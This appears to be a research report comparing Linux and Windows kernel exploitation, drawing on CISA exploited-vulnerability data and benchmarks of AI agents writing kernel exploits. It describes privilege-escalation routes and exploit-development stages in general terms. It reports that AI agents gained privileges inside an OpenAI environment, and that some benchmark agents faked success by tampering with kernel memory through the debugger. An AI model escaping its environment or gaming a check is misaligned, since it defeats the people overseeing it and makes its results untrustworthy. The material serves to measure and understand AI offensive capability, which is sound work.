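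Kernel flaws are especially useful to attackers on servers that run containers. Companies often run many programs on one Linux machine, each in a container meant to isolate it from the others. All the containers share the machine's kernel, so a program that takes over the kernel can escape its container and reach everything else on the machine. LinuxSecurity's *Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2025* (2025) reports that attackers have used CVE-2021-22555, another netfilter flaw, to do this. CISA added that flaw to the catalog in October 2025, more than four years after it became public.

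CVE-2021-22555 is one of the seven Linux kernel flaws in heise online's count for 2025. Four of the others are in code that handles USB devices such as webcams and sound cards. To exploit them, an attacker would normally have to plug in a malicious device or emulate one, so they are far more useful to someone with physical access to a phone or laptop than to a ransomware group in another country. The remaining two are a race condition in the kernel's timers and a flaw in OverlayFS, a file system that containers commonly use. In the OverlayFS flaw, the kernel mishandled the ownership of copied files, which let an ordinary user run a program with root's rights without exploiting a memory error.

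CISA listed more Linux kernel flaws in 2026 than in 2025. It had added at least eight by September 18:

- In January it added CVE-2018-14634, a privilege escalation flaw that was by then about eight years old, as SC Media's *CISA adds critical Microsoft Office, Linux Kernel, and SmarterMail vulnerabilities* reports.
- In May it added CVE-2026-31431, a new flaw known as Copy Fail.
- In June, CISA (2026) added a 2022 flaw in cgroups, the kernel feature that limits how much of a machine each container may use.
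- In late August it added an out-of-bounds write from 2022 and CVE-2026-53362, a new flaw in the kernel's networking code.
- On September 18 it added three more networking and encryption flaws on a single day.

AI agents used CVE-2026-53362 to gain privileges inside an OpenAI environment on July 19, more than five weeks before CISA listed the vulnerability, according to SecurityWeek's summary of OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

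### Linux in phones

Android's kernel is a modified version of Linux, so some flaws affect both servers and phones. The timer flaw in the three-part attack on Android is the same race condition that CISA listed for Linux in 2025. LinuxSecurity describes its exploitation as limited and targeted, and Google fixed it in the September 2025 Android updates.

Phones and company networks tend to have different attackers. Commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spyware to governments and other customers, put much of their effort into phones and browsers. In 2025, for the first time, Charrier and colleagues attributed more zero-days to these vendors and their customers than to traditional state espionage groups. An AI agent that could write Linux kernel exploits might therefore be worth more to a spyware company than to a ransomware group.

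Exploit benchmark scores from Linux servers apply only partly to phones, because an app on a phone has fewer ways to reach the kernel than an ordinary program on a server, and phone makers add their own drivers. Charrier and colleagues describe an older attack through the kernel driver for Qualcomm's graphics chips, which a typical server does not have.

Spies don't always need to exploit the kernel, either. One exploit from 2025 started in Chrome and used a flaw in the Android Runtime, which runs apps, to take over a service with system-level privileges. Another attack used malicious image files to exploit the software that reads images for a Samsung service. That service could already access every photo and video on the phone, so the attackers could take them all without gaining further privileges.

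### Gaining privileges without a kernel zero-day

Intruders on Windows have similar shortcuts. One is to exploit a logic flaw in a service that runs as SYSTEM, getting the service to do something for an ordinary user that it should refuse, without corrupting its memory. In a "link following" flaw, for example, a service opens a file without checking that the name leads to the file it expects, so a user may be able to redirect it to a protected one. Exploiting a logic flaw like this doesn't require knowing kernel addresses or predicting how the kernel will arrange its memory, and a failed attempt is less likely to crash the machine.

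Ransomware groups use Windows flaws to gain privileges. In April 2026 CISA added CVE-2025-60710, a Windows link-following flaw, to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog. Nine days later it added an access-control flaw in Microsoft Defender, the security software built into Windows. Both allow privilege escalation, and GCVE shows both with the ransomware flag.

Appliances have logic flaws too. In late 2025 Charrier's team obtained an exploit for SonicWall's SMA 1000, a device employees use to connect to a company network. The exploit's last step used a zero-day in a Python service to get from a restricted account to root. Python rules out most memory errors, but this service would run unsigned files. SonicWall fixed the flaw by making it verify signatures first.

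Vulnerable signed drivers offer a second route. Windows normally loads a kernel driver only if it has an approved digital signature, which identifies the driver's source but doesn't guarantee that it has no flaws. An attacker can install an old signed driver with a known flaw and exploit it to reach the kernel, as the BlackByte group did with RTCore64.sys. Installing a driver usually requires administrator rights, so this route is of little help to an attacker who controls only an ordinary employee's account. Attackers who have those rights use it mainly to switch off security software that even an administrator can't easily stop.

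An attacker who buys or steals an administrator's password at the start may not need an exploit. Credentials stolen from one machine, as in the Storm-2460 attacks, can also give access to many others, so a ransomware group might need a working kernel exploit on only one or two machines in a network of thousands.

Attackers can also target the software that administrators use to manage other people's computers. Cisco Talos' *2025 Talos Year in Review* found that attackers targeted management platforms and other centralised systems to get more out of each break-in. Remote support tools, for instance, often run with high privileges on every computer they serve.

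It is hard to find out how often ransomware groups use each route. The KEV catalog's ransomware flags offer some evidence. YMS360's *Full CISA KEV catalog*, a copy of the catalog, lists the 50 flaws that CISA added from April 14 to June 9, 2026, and a later page from YMS360 lists the 50 added from August 18 to September 18. Twelve of these 100 flaws have the ransomware flag:

| Kind of product | Flagged flaws |
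|---|---|
| Remote support tools (ScreenConnect, SimpleHelp) | 3 |
| Other server software (cPanel, PaperCut, TeamCity) | 3 |
| Firewalls and VPN gateways (Check Point, Palo Alto Networks) | 2 |
| Programming tools into which attackers had inserted malicious code (Nx Console, TanStack) | 2 |
| Management of virtual machines (VMware vCenter) | 1 |
| Windows security software (Microsoft Defender) | 1 |

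Only the Defender flaw lets an ordinary user take control of the operating system, although one of the SimpleHelp flaws lets a support technician gain administrator rights within that product. The pattern was similar in 2025. CISA flagged 24 of that year's additions, and SecurityWeek highlighted those in Citrix and Oracle products.

These figures understate privilege escalation. A stolen password has no CVE number, and attackers can bring their own vulnerable driver to victims who never installed the product. CISA also adds many ransomware flags late. The Biggish's *CISA silently flagged 59 ransomware bugs in 2025 without alerting defenders* reports that the agency added the flag to 59 existing entries in 2025, 16 of them for Microsoft products, so some 2026 flaws without the flag may still receive it. People who follow these attacks still regard privilege escalation as a normal part of ransomware.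 Zero Day Initiative's *The July 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) advises installing one patch quickly and notes that attackers can pair the flaw with one that lets them run code remotely, "as we often see in ransomware".

### Many patches, few known attacks

The number of flaws a company patches is a much worse guide to what attackers use. Tenable counted 1,130 flaws fixed in Microsoft's monthly releases in 2025. The largest category was privilege escalation, at 38.3%, or roughly 430 flaws. The October 2026 release alone fixed 1,413, and November's fixed 1,094, of which 726 were in Windows and 174 in Office, Otto reports.

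When Microsoft released its November 2026 patches, attackers were exploiting only one of the flaws, a spoofing flaw in Outlook that did not give them control of a machine. A specially made message file could make Outlook connect to a network location the attacker controlled without showing the usual warning. About one in 1,000 of the flaws patched that month was an exploited zero-day, compared with about 21 in 1,000 in 2025. Most of that drop comes from the large increase in patches.

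With so many flaws, even specialists struggle to see which ones matter. Microsoft has begun to sort them into "risk cohorts", according to Zero Day Initiative's *The October 2026 Security Update Review* (2026). Dustin Childs, who wrote the review, welcomed the change and compared it to Microsoft's old security bulletins, each of which could cover several flaws in one component.

Linux has the same problem. The kernel's developers give CVE numbers to a very wide range of bug fixes and published 481 in less than four weeks of July 2026. In *Linux kernel CVEs published since 2026-07-01*, Sultan (2026) had a language model sort through all of them and concluded that none was an industry-wide emergency, although some less common setups were at risk. Ranking them by severity score might not have identified the important ones. Copy Fail, which attackers later exploited, scored 7.8 out of 10, the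 same as many flaws that nobody is known to have used.

### What share of exploited flaws a Linux test covers

CISA's catalog lists only flaws with evidence of exploitation, so it is a better basis for judging how much of the problem a Linux-only benchmark covers. The 100 entries from 2026 include 12 flaws in operating systems or phones that CISA describes as a way to gain privileges. That count excludes network appliances and add-on products such as website control panels.

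| Platform | April 14 to June 9 | August 18 to September 18 | Total | With ransomware flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Linux kernel | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Linux programs outside the kernel | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Android and Pixel phones | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **5** | **7** | **12** | **1** |

A test confined to the Linux kernel covers four of these 12 flaws, or a third. The table omits the three Linux kernel flaws from September 18 because CISA's descriptions don't mention privilege escalation. Attackers may well have used them for that purpose, and including them would raise the share to seven of 15.

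The answer changes more if only kernel flaws count, because Linux then has four of the five. Three of the four Windows flaws are logic flaws, two in Defender and one in the Windows Update Stack. The fourth is a memory error in Advanced Local Procedure Call, much of which runs in the kernel. The result is reversed for ransomware, where the only flagged flaw is one of the two in Defender. A benchmark of kernel memory errors would not have included that flaw, whichever operating system it used.

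With so few entries, one busy week at CISA can shift these shares. The catalog also records when CISA learned of an attack or decided to act on it, which may be long after the attack. The flaws in the two Linux programs outside the kernel date from 2015, and in May 2026 CISA added several Microsoft flaws from 2008 to 2010.

Four known additions from the rest of 2026 make little difference, bringing the Linux kernel's share to five of 16. CISA added the old Linux flaw CVE-2018-14634 in January, two Windows privilege escalation flaws in February (in the Desktop Window Manager and Remote Desktop Services), and the link-following flaw CVE-2025-60710 on April 13, a day before the first of the two periods began.

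In 2025, Windows made up a larger share of the exploited kernel flaws that attackers could use without plugging in a device. Attackers exploited at least seven flaws in the Windows kernel and its drivers that year: three in CLFS and one each in win32k, a fax modem driver, the cloud files driver and the core of the kernel. CISA (2025) lists the flaw in the kernel's core as a race condition. Only three of the seven Linux kernel flaws in that year's catalog could be used without a malicious device, so a Linux test would have covered at most three of these ten flaws.

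## How attacking the Windows kernel differs from attacking Linux

A Linux test can be informative about Windows if exploiting the two kernels takes similar skills. The reasoning required is largely the same, but an agent attacking Windows has to work without source code, readable patches and some useful debugging tools. The two kernels also have different defences and expose different code to attack, and a few of these differences make Windows easier to attack.

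### What the two tasks share

Two surveys, both titled *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), break kernel exploitation into stages. Kurmus, Mambretti and colleagues (2025) list five: find a flaw, find an input that reaches it, work out exactly what the attacker can control, choose a route to the goal, and combine all this into a working program. They studied Linux but consider much of the research applicable to Windows and Apple's systems. Hu, Ding and colleagues analyzed 121 public Linux exploits. These went from flaw to exploit primitive to final goal, much as the Storm-2460 exploit did on Windows.

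The flaws are similar as well. Jang and colleagues classify 15 of the 20 Linux flaws in KEX-bench and 12 of the 20 Windows flaws as use-after-free or out-of-bounds writes. The Windows set also has five untrusted pointer dereferences, a type missing from the Linux set. These can be easier to exploit, because a driver that writes to whatever address a program supplies nearly provides an exploit primitive by itself.

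Reasoning about timing also carries over from Linux to Windows. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) describes a race condition in the Linux code that combines several network cards into one. If the kernel adds a card to the list while it is sending a packet through each card in turn, the sending code can use memory it has already released. Exploit Intel, which builds automated exploit pipelines, had AI agents analyse a Windows race that Microsoft patched in March 2026. The Windows kernel could free a record about a file while another part of the kernel was still reading it.

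Agents also work similarly on both kernels. In the KEX-bench tasks they solved, they typically reached the faulty code, confirmed this with a crash, inspected kernel memory in a debugger and revised their program until the primitive worked.

### Source code and compiled code

The Linux kernel's source code is public, so an agent can search its more than 30 million lines of C for every place that frees a particular object and read the developers' comments. Microsoft distributes Windows as compiled code, which lacks the comments, most names and the definitions of data structures. An attacker therefore has to reverse-engineer it, usually with a decompiler, which turns processor instructions back into rough C.

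Agents depend heavily on the quality of that rough C. When Bajaj and colleagues searched Windows drivers for flaws, language models did poorly on binary code unless a decompiler translated it first. The models reported fewer false flaws when the decompiler correctly identified which values were pointers to structures, and they did better when functions and variables had meaningful names. Microsoft publishes debugging symbols, which include function names, for its own drivers, but other companies' drivers usually come without them. So the researchers had a language model invent suitable names before it looked for flaws.

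All this makes Windows harder to attack, but not prohibitively so. While studying a closed-source Apple driver, the same researchers once forgot to start the decompiler. The agent switched to a tool that only lists processor instructions and still found problems.

### Reading a patch

A Linux patch shows which source lines changed. The fix for the network card flaw replaced one line, and anyone who read it could see which check had been unreliable. For Windows, an attacker has to get the compiled files from before and after the update, decompile both, match up their functions and look for differences. This is called binary patch comparison, and it is difficult mainly because a monthly update changes many things unrelated to the flaw.

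Exploit Intel's agents compared two versions of the core Windows kernel file. Their comparison tool matched 70,440 functions, of which 363 had changed. The agents identified eight of these as relevant, based on their names and how completely Microsoft had rewritten them. Microsoft had also left a label in the new file that named the part of Windows it was fixing. The comparison took 15 minutes and cost $1.17.

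The agents spent much of that time getting the right files. They first downloaded the same version twice, then found that the version numbers in Microsoft's advisory did not match those in an index of Windows files. They had only a patched machine to test on, so they never triggered the flaw. The experiment is good evidence that agents can compare Windows patches cheaply, but not that they can exploit the flaws they find.

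Windows patches are harder to read than Linux patches, but not by much for an agent with the right tools. The enormous releases of autumn 2026 may make it harder to find each fix by comparing the code before and after a patch, because they contain more changes. KEX-bench gives its agents the patch, which removes some of this work.

Linux patches also give attackers a head start. Kernel developers publish fixes before all distributions (packaged versions of Linux, such as Ubuntu or Debian) have delivered them to users. According to OtterSec's *OtterRoot*, a researcher used this gap to write a netfilter exploit that remained useful for about two months. Microsoft normally releases a patch and its advisory together, so users can install the fix as soon as attackers can study it.

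### Public write-ups and training data

An agent can also draw on what its model learned in training, and outsiders have published more about exploiting Linux than Windows. Kurmus and colleagues attribute the research focus on Linux to its open source code, wide use and good analysis tools. Google's kernelCTF bounty program adds to the published material because it pays for working Linux kernel exploits only after the researchers publish them with an explanation of each stage.

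Published material on Windows kernel exploits is less complete than on Linux ones. Kaspersky's study of CLFS is detailed, but companies that investigate attacks often leave out the exploit itself. STAR Labs' *My `Blind Date` with CVE-2025-29824* (2025) describes working out the flaw behind the Storm-2460 attacks without any public sample of the exploit. A model that learned from public text was probably trained on many more worked examples for Linux, which would make Linux tasks easier for it. This is an inference from the amount of published material, because AI companies do not list all their training data.

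### Debugging tools

Anyone can compile Linux with extra checks. The most useful is KASAN, the Kernel Address Sanitizer, which reports many invalid memory accesses as soon as they happen. For example, it can report a use-after-free that would otherwise go unnoticed and name the function responsible. People outside Microsoft cannot recompile Windows this way. Windows includes Driver Verifier, but it catches only some of the same mistakes in compiled drivers.

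Windows testing also takes more setup. KEX-bench uses two virtual machines for each Windows task, one running the vulnerable system and the other running Microsoft's WinDbg debugger. For Linux, its agents get the GDB debugger, the source code and a kernel with KASAN. Microsoft's licence forbids Jang and colleagues from redistributing their Windows virtual machines, so other researchers have to build their own.

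Because of this difference, Bajaj and colleagues used different methods on the two systems. On Linux they ran a fuzzer guided by a language model and found about 200 distinct crashes. Getting arbitrary Windows drivers to run in a test environment is difficult, so there they used symbolic execution, which calculates whether any input could lead a program to a given point. Most of the agents' suggestions were wrong, and although symbolic execution eliminated many false reports, a person still had to sort through the rest. Asking an agent for an input that would trigger the flaw rarely worked.

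Some of the difficulties on Windows are mundane. Exploit Intel's agent wrote its test program in one step but then took 28 steps to compile it, mostly because two Windows command interpreters handled quotation marks differently. A well-prepared set of tools, such as the one KEX-bench provides, removes that obstacle. A more lasting disadvantage is that Windows has nothing as good as Linux's KASAN.

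### How each kernel hands out memory

To exploit a use-after-free, an attacker has to know what the kernel will put in the released memory. In both kernels, the allocator, which is the code that hands out memory, tends to group pieces of similar size. Linux also keeps some kinds of object in separate groups, so that one kind cannot easily take another's place. Windows gives its drivers memory from the pool, which Microsoft rebuilt in 2019, and places small pieces partly at random.

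An agent struggled with these rules even on Linux, where it could read them. Bajaj and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write an exploit for the network card flaw. The kernel's checks kept stopping the exploit, and the agent spent two days trying to get around them. It also tried to fill the freed memory with kinds of object that Linux now keeps elsewhere, and noticed the mistake only when the attempt failed. A human expert then found a way past the checks and explained the allocator to the agent, which finished the exploit and won a $10,000 kernelCTF bounty.

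The Windows and Linux allocators make the two tasks different, but neither clearly harder. Memorised knowledge of which Linux objects fit where is useless on Windows, but an agent that can work out such rules from experiments should do better on both.

### Which code an ordinary program can reach

The flaws in KEX-bench give a rough picture of which parts of each kernel attackers can reach from an ordinary account.

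| Kernel | Component | What it does | Flaws in KEX-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | netfilter | Filters network traffic | 8 |
| Linux | Traffic control | Decides the order and speed at which packets leave | 4 |
| Linux | BPF | Runs small programs inside the kernel | 4 |
| Linux | Other | File systems, performance monitoring and notifications | 4 |
| Windows | Streaming drivers | Carry audio and video between devices and programs | 6 |
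| Windows | CLFS | Keeps logs | 4 |
| Windows | Socket driver | Gives programs access to the network | 3 |
| Windows | win32k | Handles windows, input and graphics | 2 |
| Windows | Other | Five separate components, including the core of the kernel | 5 |

Linux normally lets only root configure netfilter or traffic control. Ordinary users can often reach that kernel code anyway through user namespaces, which give a program root's powers inside a confined environment but not over the rest of the machine. STAR Labs' *When AI Makes 0-Days Feel Like N-Days* (2026) describes a traffic control exploit that works only if the system lets ordinary users create these namespaces. A similar setting controls whether ordinary users can load BPF programs. The kernel checks these programs for safety before running them, but mistakes in that check have been exploitable.

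Distributions can close off these components, but doing so can disrupt legitimate software. Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction* says that turning off user namespaces for ordinary users breaks too many applications, including desktop environments and container software. Since version 23.10, Ubuntu has instead limited them to programs with a legitimate need. The security company Qualys found three ways around the restriction, and Ubuntu accepts that the restriction reduces the exposed code but does not directly stop kernel exploits.

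Windows has no equivalent switch for most of its exposed components. Any program running from an ordinary account can usually call them, as the history of win32k and CLFS shows, so reaching the code takes less preparation than on Linux. But an agent has to work out the format of a valid request from compiled code. In KEX-bench, agents without a reference PoC crashed Windows much less often than Linux, which suggests this is a serious obstacle.

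### Defences against finding the target

KASLR hides the kernel's location on both systems. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Self-Protection* classes it as a probabilistic defence, which an attacker can overcome by learning enough about the running machine. It also notes that KASLR makes leaked addresses more valuable, so Linux tries to stop leaks. Since version 4.15, for example, its standard way of printing an address has disguised the real value.

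Until recently, Windows disclosed kernel addresses far more freely than Linux. In *KASLR Leaks Restriction*, which the training company Winsider Seminars & Solutions published in November 2023, Yarden Shafir explains that a program with normal user rights could get these addresses through several well-known functions. KASLR was therefore little protection against local privilege escalation, although Windows already refused such requests from tightly sandboxed programs. From version 24H2, the functions still return results but leave the addresses blank, unless the program has turned on a debugging privilege that Microsoft normally reserves for administrators.

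Windows has thus lost one of its main attractions as a target. Some leaks remain, however. STAR Labs' *(CVE-2025-55336) Windows Cloud Files Mini Filter Driver Information Disclosure* describes one that affected both 24H2 and its successor, 25H2.

The change also makes part of KEX-bench out of date. Jang and colleagues include tasks on leaking a kernel address for Linux but not for Windows, reasoning that ordinary Windows programs can get these addresses without exploiting a flaw. That is true only of versions before 24H2, so an agent that solved their Windows tasks would still need a way to get an address on an up-to-date machine.

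### Defences against taking control

Kernel developers also try to limit what an attacker can do with corrupted memory. One basic protection prevents anyone from changing the kernel's code or running data as code. Linux enforces this from within the kernel, so an attacker who controls enough kernel memory may be able to turn it off. Windows can instead enforce it from outside the kernel with virtualization-based security, in which a hypervisor (a layer of software beneath the operating system) decides which memory may contain code. With this enabled, even an attacker who can write anywhere in the ordinary kernel's memory cannot add new code to it.

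Attackers can try to reuse code already in the kernel by changing an address that the kernel is about to jump to. Windows uses Control Flow Guard to check that such a jump leads to the start of a legitimate function. On recent processors, Windows can also keep a protected copy of functions' return addresses. Linux has optional checks of the same kind.

These protections make it harder to redirect the processor, the goal of six Linux tasks in KEX-bench, but do much less to stop an attacker who changes only data. Storm-2460's exploit overwrote its own process's token, which Windows must keep writable because it changes tokens in normal use. Jang and colleagues chose an arbitrary address write as the Windows goal partly because well-known ways to gain SYSTEM rights need only such a write.

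Linux's defences also have gaps. Hu and colleagues examined 51 defences and judged 31 obsolete or possible to bypass. They found no defence against 23 of the 64 attack techniques they identified. Linux distributions also turn on different defences, so an exploit that fails on one machine may work on another with the same flaw.

### One exploit, many machines

Each Linux distribution chooses a kernel version, modifies it and compiles it with its own settings. An exploit often contains addresses and offsets that are correct for only one of the resulting builds. Linux kernel documentation describes an option that shuffles the layout of sensitive structures in each build, which makes exploits harder to adapt. Entries to kernelCTF include a separate version of the exploit for each target build.

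In July, Openwall (2026), an open-source security project, published results from testing one Linux flaw on dozens of systems. The exploit worked on Debian 12 and 13 with default settings, but Debian 11 was safe because its older kernel never received the change that made the attack possible. Fedora 40 was safe when first released, but an ordinary update made it vulnerable. Ubuntu 26.04 had the flaw, but its restriction on user namespaces blocked the exploit.

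Attackers can overcome much of the variety among Linux builds with enough preparation. SecPod's *CVE-2026-64531 OVSwrap Linux kernel local privilege escalation* describes a public exploit, apparently for the same flaw, that comes with data for about 800 specific builds and tries to calculate the values for others. OtterSec's netfilter exploit runs on different builds without changes, and kernelXDK, an open-source library, is meant to make such exploits easier to write. AI agents are well suited to collecting offsets, which is tedious for people.

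Windows is much more uniform than Linux. Microsoft compiles it centrally, so two computers with the same release, processor type and monthly update run the same kernel file. STAR Labs lists 11 affected releases for CVE-2025-55336, counting desktop and server versions. Each release also gets a new build every month, and an exploit may need different offsets for some of them, but there are still far fewer Windows builds than kernel builds across all Linux distributions. An exploit that works on the current builds of a few releases can probably reach most of the Windows machines in a company.

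Benchmarks don't measure how many computers an exploit would work on, because each task uses one known build. An agent's exploit for a Linux task may work on only a small fraction of Linux servers, while an exploit for a common Windows build could work on millions of computers.

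## What the Linux kernel benchmarks measure

Public source code, readable patches and good debugging tools help people attack the Linux kernel and help researchers build tests on it. Most of the flaws in these tests come from two Google projects, kernelCTF and syzbot. People submit working exploits to kernelCTF, while syzbot automatically finds and reports crashes, so the same score means different things depending on which project supplied the flaws.

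### kernelCTF and syzbot

Google sets up several target systems for its kernelCTF bounties and pays researchers who break into them using either an unknown flaw or one that was only just fixed. The name refers to "capture the flag" contests, in which players prove a break-in by reading a secret string.

A kernelCTF entry contains almost everything needed to build a benchmark task. Wang and colleagues list the kernel image, the exact source version, the build settings, the working exploit, a description of the flaw, an explanation of the exploit and references to the patch. Since somebody has already exploited the flaw, an agent's failure can't be due to the task being impossible.

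Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) chose kernelCTF for *Patch-to-PoC* partly because general lists of Linux CVEs include flaws that may be impossible to trigger. They also wanted published exploits to compare with their agents' work, and some flaws disclosed after the models' training cutoffs.

The collection is narrow, however. Of the 100 flaws Pu and colleagues used, 84 were in networking code, including 34 in netfilter. Eighty-two were use-after-frees or closely related double frees, in which the kernel releases the same memory twice. Bounty hunters look where they expect to win, so a high score on kernelCTF flaws mostly shows skill with these kinds of flaws.

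syzbot needs no human researcher. It runs a fuzzer, syzkaller, which sends the kernel large numbers of generated system calls and watches for errors. Each syzbot report in ExploitGym came with a kernel image, the build settings, the fix and a reproducer, a short C program that triggers the error again.

A report like this shows that a bug is real, but not that an attacker could gain anything from it. Pu and colleagues point out that syzbot tests the whole kernel, including code that only privileged users can reach. A crash in that code doesn't help an attacker who is still trying to gain privileges. Other bugs may give an attacker too little control, for example by letting the kernel read a few bytes from the wrong place but never write any. Wang and colleagues saw signs of this problem in the browser part of their benchmark, where agents exploited a larger share of the flaws that people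 had reported than of those a fuzzer had found.

syzbot also misses many flaws that attackers can use, because it favours errors that recur reliably. Only three of the 100 kernelCTF flaws were also within syzbot's reach, according to Pu and colleagues. The race condition that Bajaj and colleagues found in the network card code had survived more than four years of continuous fuzzing. A fuzzer spends its time on inputs that reach new code, and this race produces no sign of progress until two threads collide at exactly the right moment. syzbot flaws thus tend to be easy to trigger but may be impossible to exploit, while kernelCTF flaws are often hard to trigger but always have a working exploit.

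### Why researchers test on Linux

Researchers test on Linux partly because it is convenient. They can download the source code of an old kernel, leave out one fix, and compile the result with KASAN, an error detector that outsiders can't build into Windows. Pu and colleagues built a system that automates this. It takes a patch's identifier, builds the kernel as it stood just before that patch, and starts it in a virtual machine.

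Linux's licence, unlike Microsoft's, lets anyone share a virtual machine that runs it, so other teams can repeat the test. These machines are cheap to run in large numbers, and an agent that crashes one can restart it from a saved state. Pu and colleagues spent an average of about $4 per flaw with their main model. kernelCTF also provides documented exploits for free.

Other reasons concern risk, since Linux runs so many servers and phones. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, notes that ExploitGym's three kinds of target cover large fractions of the world's most used software. Linux patches can also give attackers a long head start. Pu and colleagues write that a patch often takes dozens of days, and sometimes more than half a year, to get from the main version of the kernel to the versions people run.

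These risks justify testing Linux but not leaving out Windows, the target of the best-documented kernel exploits used by ransomware groups. Windows is therefore missing from most benchmarks mainly for convenience, and the number of Linux tasks doesn't indicate where attacks happen.

### From a patch to a crash

In *Patch-to-PoC*, published in February 2026, Pu and colleagues tested whether an agent could use a patch to write a program that triggers the flaw the patch fixes. The agent received the changed lines of code and the developers' message explaining the change. It could search the kernel's source code, write and run programs in a virtual machine, and inspect the kernel with a debugger. It had no internet access.

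With GPT-5.1 Codex Max at its highest reasoning setting, the agent succeeded on 56 of the 100 kernelCTF flaws. Successful runs took 12 minutes on average and 34 at most, although the limit was ten hours. A second run over all 100 succeeded on 52, bringing the number of flaws triggered at least once to 63. A third attempt at the rest added one more, and further attempts added none.

Since many kernelCTF exploits are public, the model might have reproduced them from its training data. Pu and colleagues checked this by splitting the flaws at September 30, 2024, when that data ended. The agent succeeded on 59% of the older flaws and 52% of the newer ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so memorization was probably not the main reason for its success.

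Race conditions were much harder for the agent, which triggered seven of 24, compared with 49 of the other 76 flaws. Even excluding races, out-of-bounds errors were easier than use-after-frees and double frees, which require the agent to work out when the kernel releases an object and what might still use it afterwards.

Pu and colleagues examined 13 publicly explained flaws that no version of the agent triggered. The agent had misunderstood or only partly understood eight of them. Two other failures came from the difficulty of winning a race condition, and three from problems with the test environment. In one of the eight, the patch and its message mentioned only one kind of kernel object, so the agent kept trying to corrupt that kind, while the real exploit corrupted a related one.

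The researchers also tested the agent with less help, partly to learn whether the method might work on closed-source systems. The main model's score fell by one point without the debugger and from 56 to 39 without the developers' messages. The tests only loosely resembled working on Windows, because the agent still had the source code, a readable patch and KASAN. But the results suggest that an explanation of the flaw helps an agent more than a debugger does.

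All these successes are crashes, which are much weaker results than exploits. KASAN reports a use-after-free as soon as the kernel touches the freed memory, so the agent doesn't have to fill that memory with useful data or control what the kernel does next. On a kernel without KASAN, the same program might have no visible effect.

A crash is also easier to fake. The automatic check accepted any kernel crash, so Pu and colleagues inspected the main model's successes by hand to confirm that each involved the right flaw. They counted four runs across their tests as failures because the agent had used the debugger to tamper with the kernel, for instance by changing its memory.

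An attacker working from a patch still has to trigger the flaw, and *Patch-to-PoC* shows that an agent could often do this for a few dollars. Defenders can use the same programs that trigger the flaw to find out which of their kernel versions are vulnerable.

### From a crash to full privileges

ExploitGym, which Wang and colleagues published in May 2026, gives the agent a crash and tests whether it can turn that crash into a working exploit. Of its 898 tasks, 520 involve flaws in ordinary programs and libraries, such as the video software FFmpeg. Another 185 involve V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and 193 involve the Linux kernel.

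For each kernel task, the agent receives the source code, the build settings, the compiled kernel, a script that starts the kernel, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. For syzbot flaws, that input is the reproducer. Giving the agent the original exploit for a kernelCTF flaw would reveal the answer, so people and AI agents together cut each exploit down until it only triggered the flaw. They also removed advice on exploitation from the descriptions. The agent does not normally see the patch, and it can download software packages but cannot search the web.

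The agent then attacks a separate virtual machine, where its program runs in a restricted sandbox. The flag, a secret string, is on a storage device that the program can't open, even with root privileges inside a user namespace.

An AI judge then reads the full record of the run and rejects the attempt if the agent used a different flaw or reproduced a known public exploit. Wang and colleagues used two judges, based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and sent disagreements to human reviewers. To check the judges, two of the authors labelled a sample of runs. On the 58 runs with a clear answer, the GPT-5.5 judge matched their labels every time and the Claude judge 56 times. In both of its mistakes, the Claude judge accepted an attempt it should have rejected. The Claude judge was the only one used for Claude Mythos Preview, so that model's score may be slightly too high.

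The main results come from a single two-hour attempt at each task, with selected defences turned off. Wang and colleagues then turned those defences on and reran each model only on the tasks it had solved.

| Target | Tasks | GPT-5.5, defences off | GPT-5.5, defences on | Mythos Preview, defences off | Mythos Preview, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 520 | 71 | 10 | 107 | 25 |
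| V8 | 185 | 27 | 3 | 38 | 17 |
| Linux kernel | 193 | 22 | 8 | 12 | 3 |
| **Total** | **898** | **120** | **21** | **157** | **45** |

GPT-5.5 solved 11% of the kernel tasks with defences off, and Mythos Preview solved 6%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved one task each. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1 solved none. Wang and colleagues consider kernel success an especially important sign of advanced ability because it clearly separated the two best models from the rest.

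Mythos Preview solved the most ExploitGym tasks overall, but GPT-5.5 solved more of the kernel tasks. Mythos Preview solved about a fifth of the tasks in each of the other two groups but a much smaller share of the kernel tasks, while GPT-5.5 did almost as well on the kernel as elsewhere. The comparison isn't exact, since Mythos Preview also received slightly different instructions, and chance may explain part of the ten-task gap. Still, a model's total on ExploitGym is a poor guide to how well it exploits kernels.

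For kernel tasks, the defences are KASLR and a restriction on user namespaces. Some agents got past KASLR by overwriting text that the kernel keeps in writable memory. Others used side-channel leaks, which reveal addresses indirectly, for example through timing. With the defences on, eight of GPT-5.5's original 22 successes remained. The lower count is a better guide to what an attacker could do on a well-protected server, but it may be too low for systems that let ordinary users create namespaces.

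An agent can also fail for reasons unrelated to its skill when defences are on. If the restriction on namespaces blocks all access to the faulty code, no exploit for that flaw will work. Wang and colleagues also didn't rerun failed tasks, so they could not count any that a model might have solved on a second attempt.

The share of kernel tasks solved is also hard to interpret because some flaws in the benchmark may not be exploitable, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They don't say how many of the 193 kernel flaws came from syzbot, but kernelCTF had released only 116 cases by November 24, 2025, according to Pu and colleagues. Unless kernelCTF grew very quickly over the following months, dozens of the flaws must have come from syzbot. GPT-5.5 may therefore have solved well over 11% of the solvable tasks.

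More time would probably have raised the scores too. Across the whole benchmark, GPT-5.5 reached the two-hour limit on 36% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 24%. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours, Mythos Preview kept producing new exploits well after the second hour, but Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes. Criminals have no reason to stop after two hours, and cost wouldn't deter many of them, since GPT-5.5 used about $35 of computing per task.

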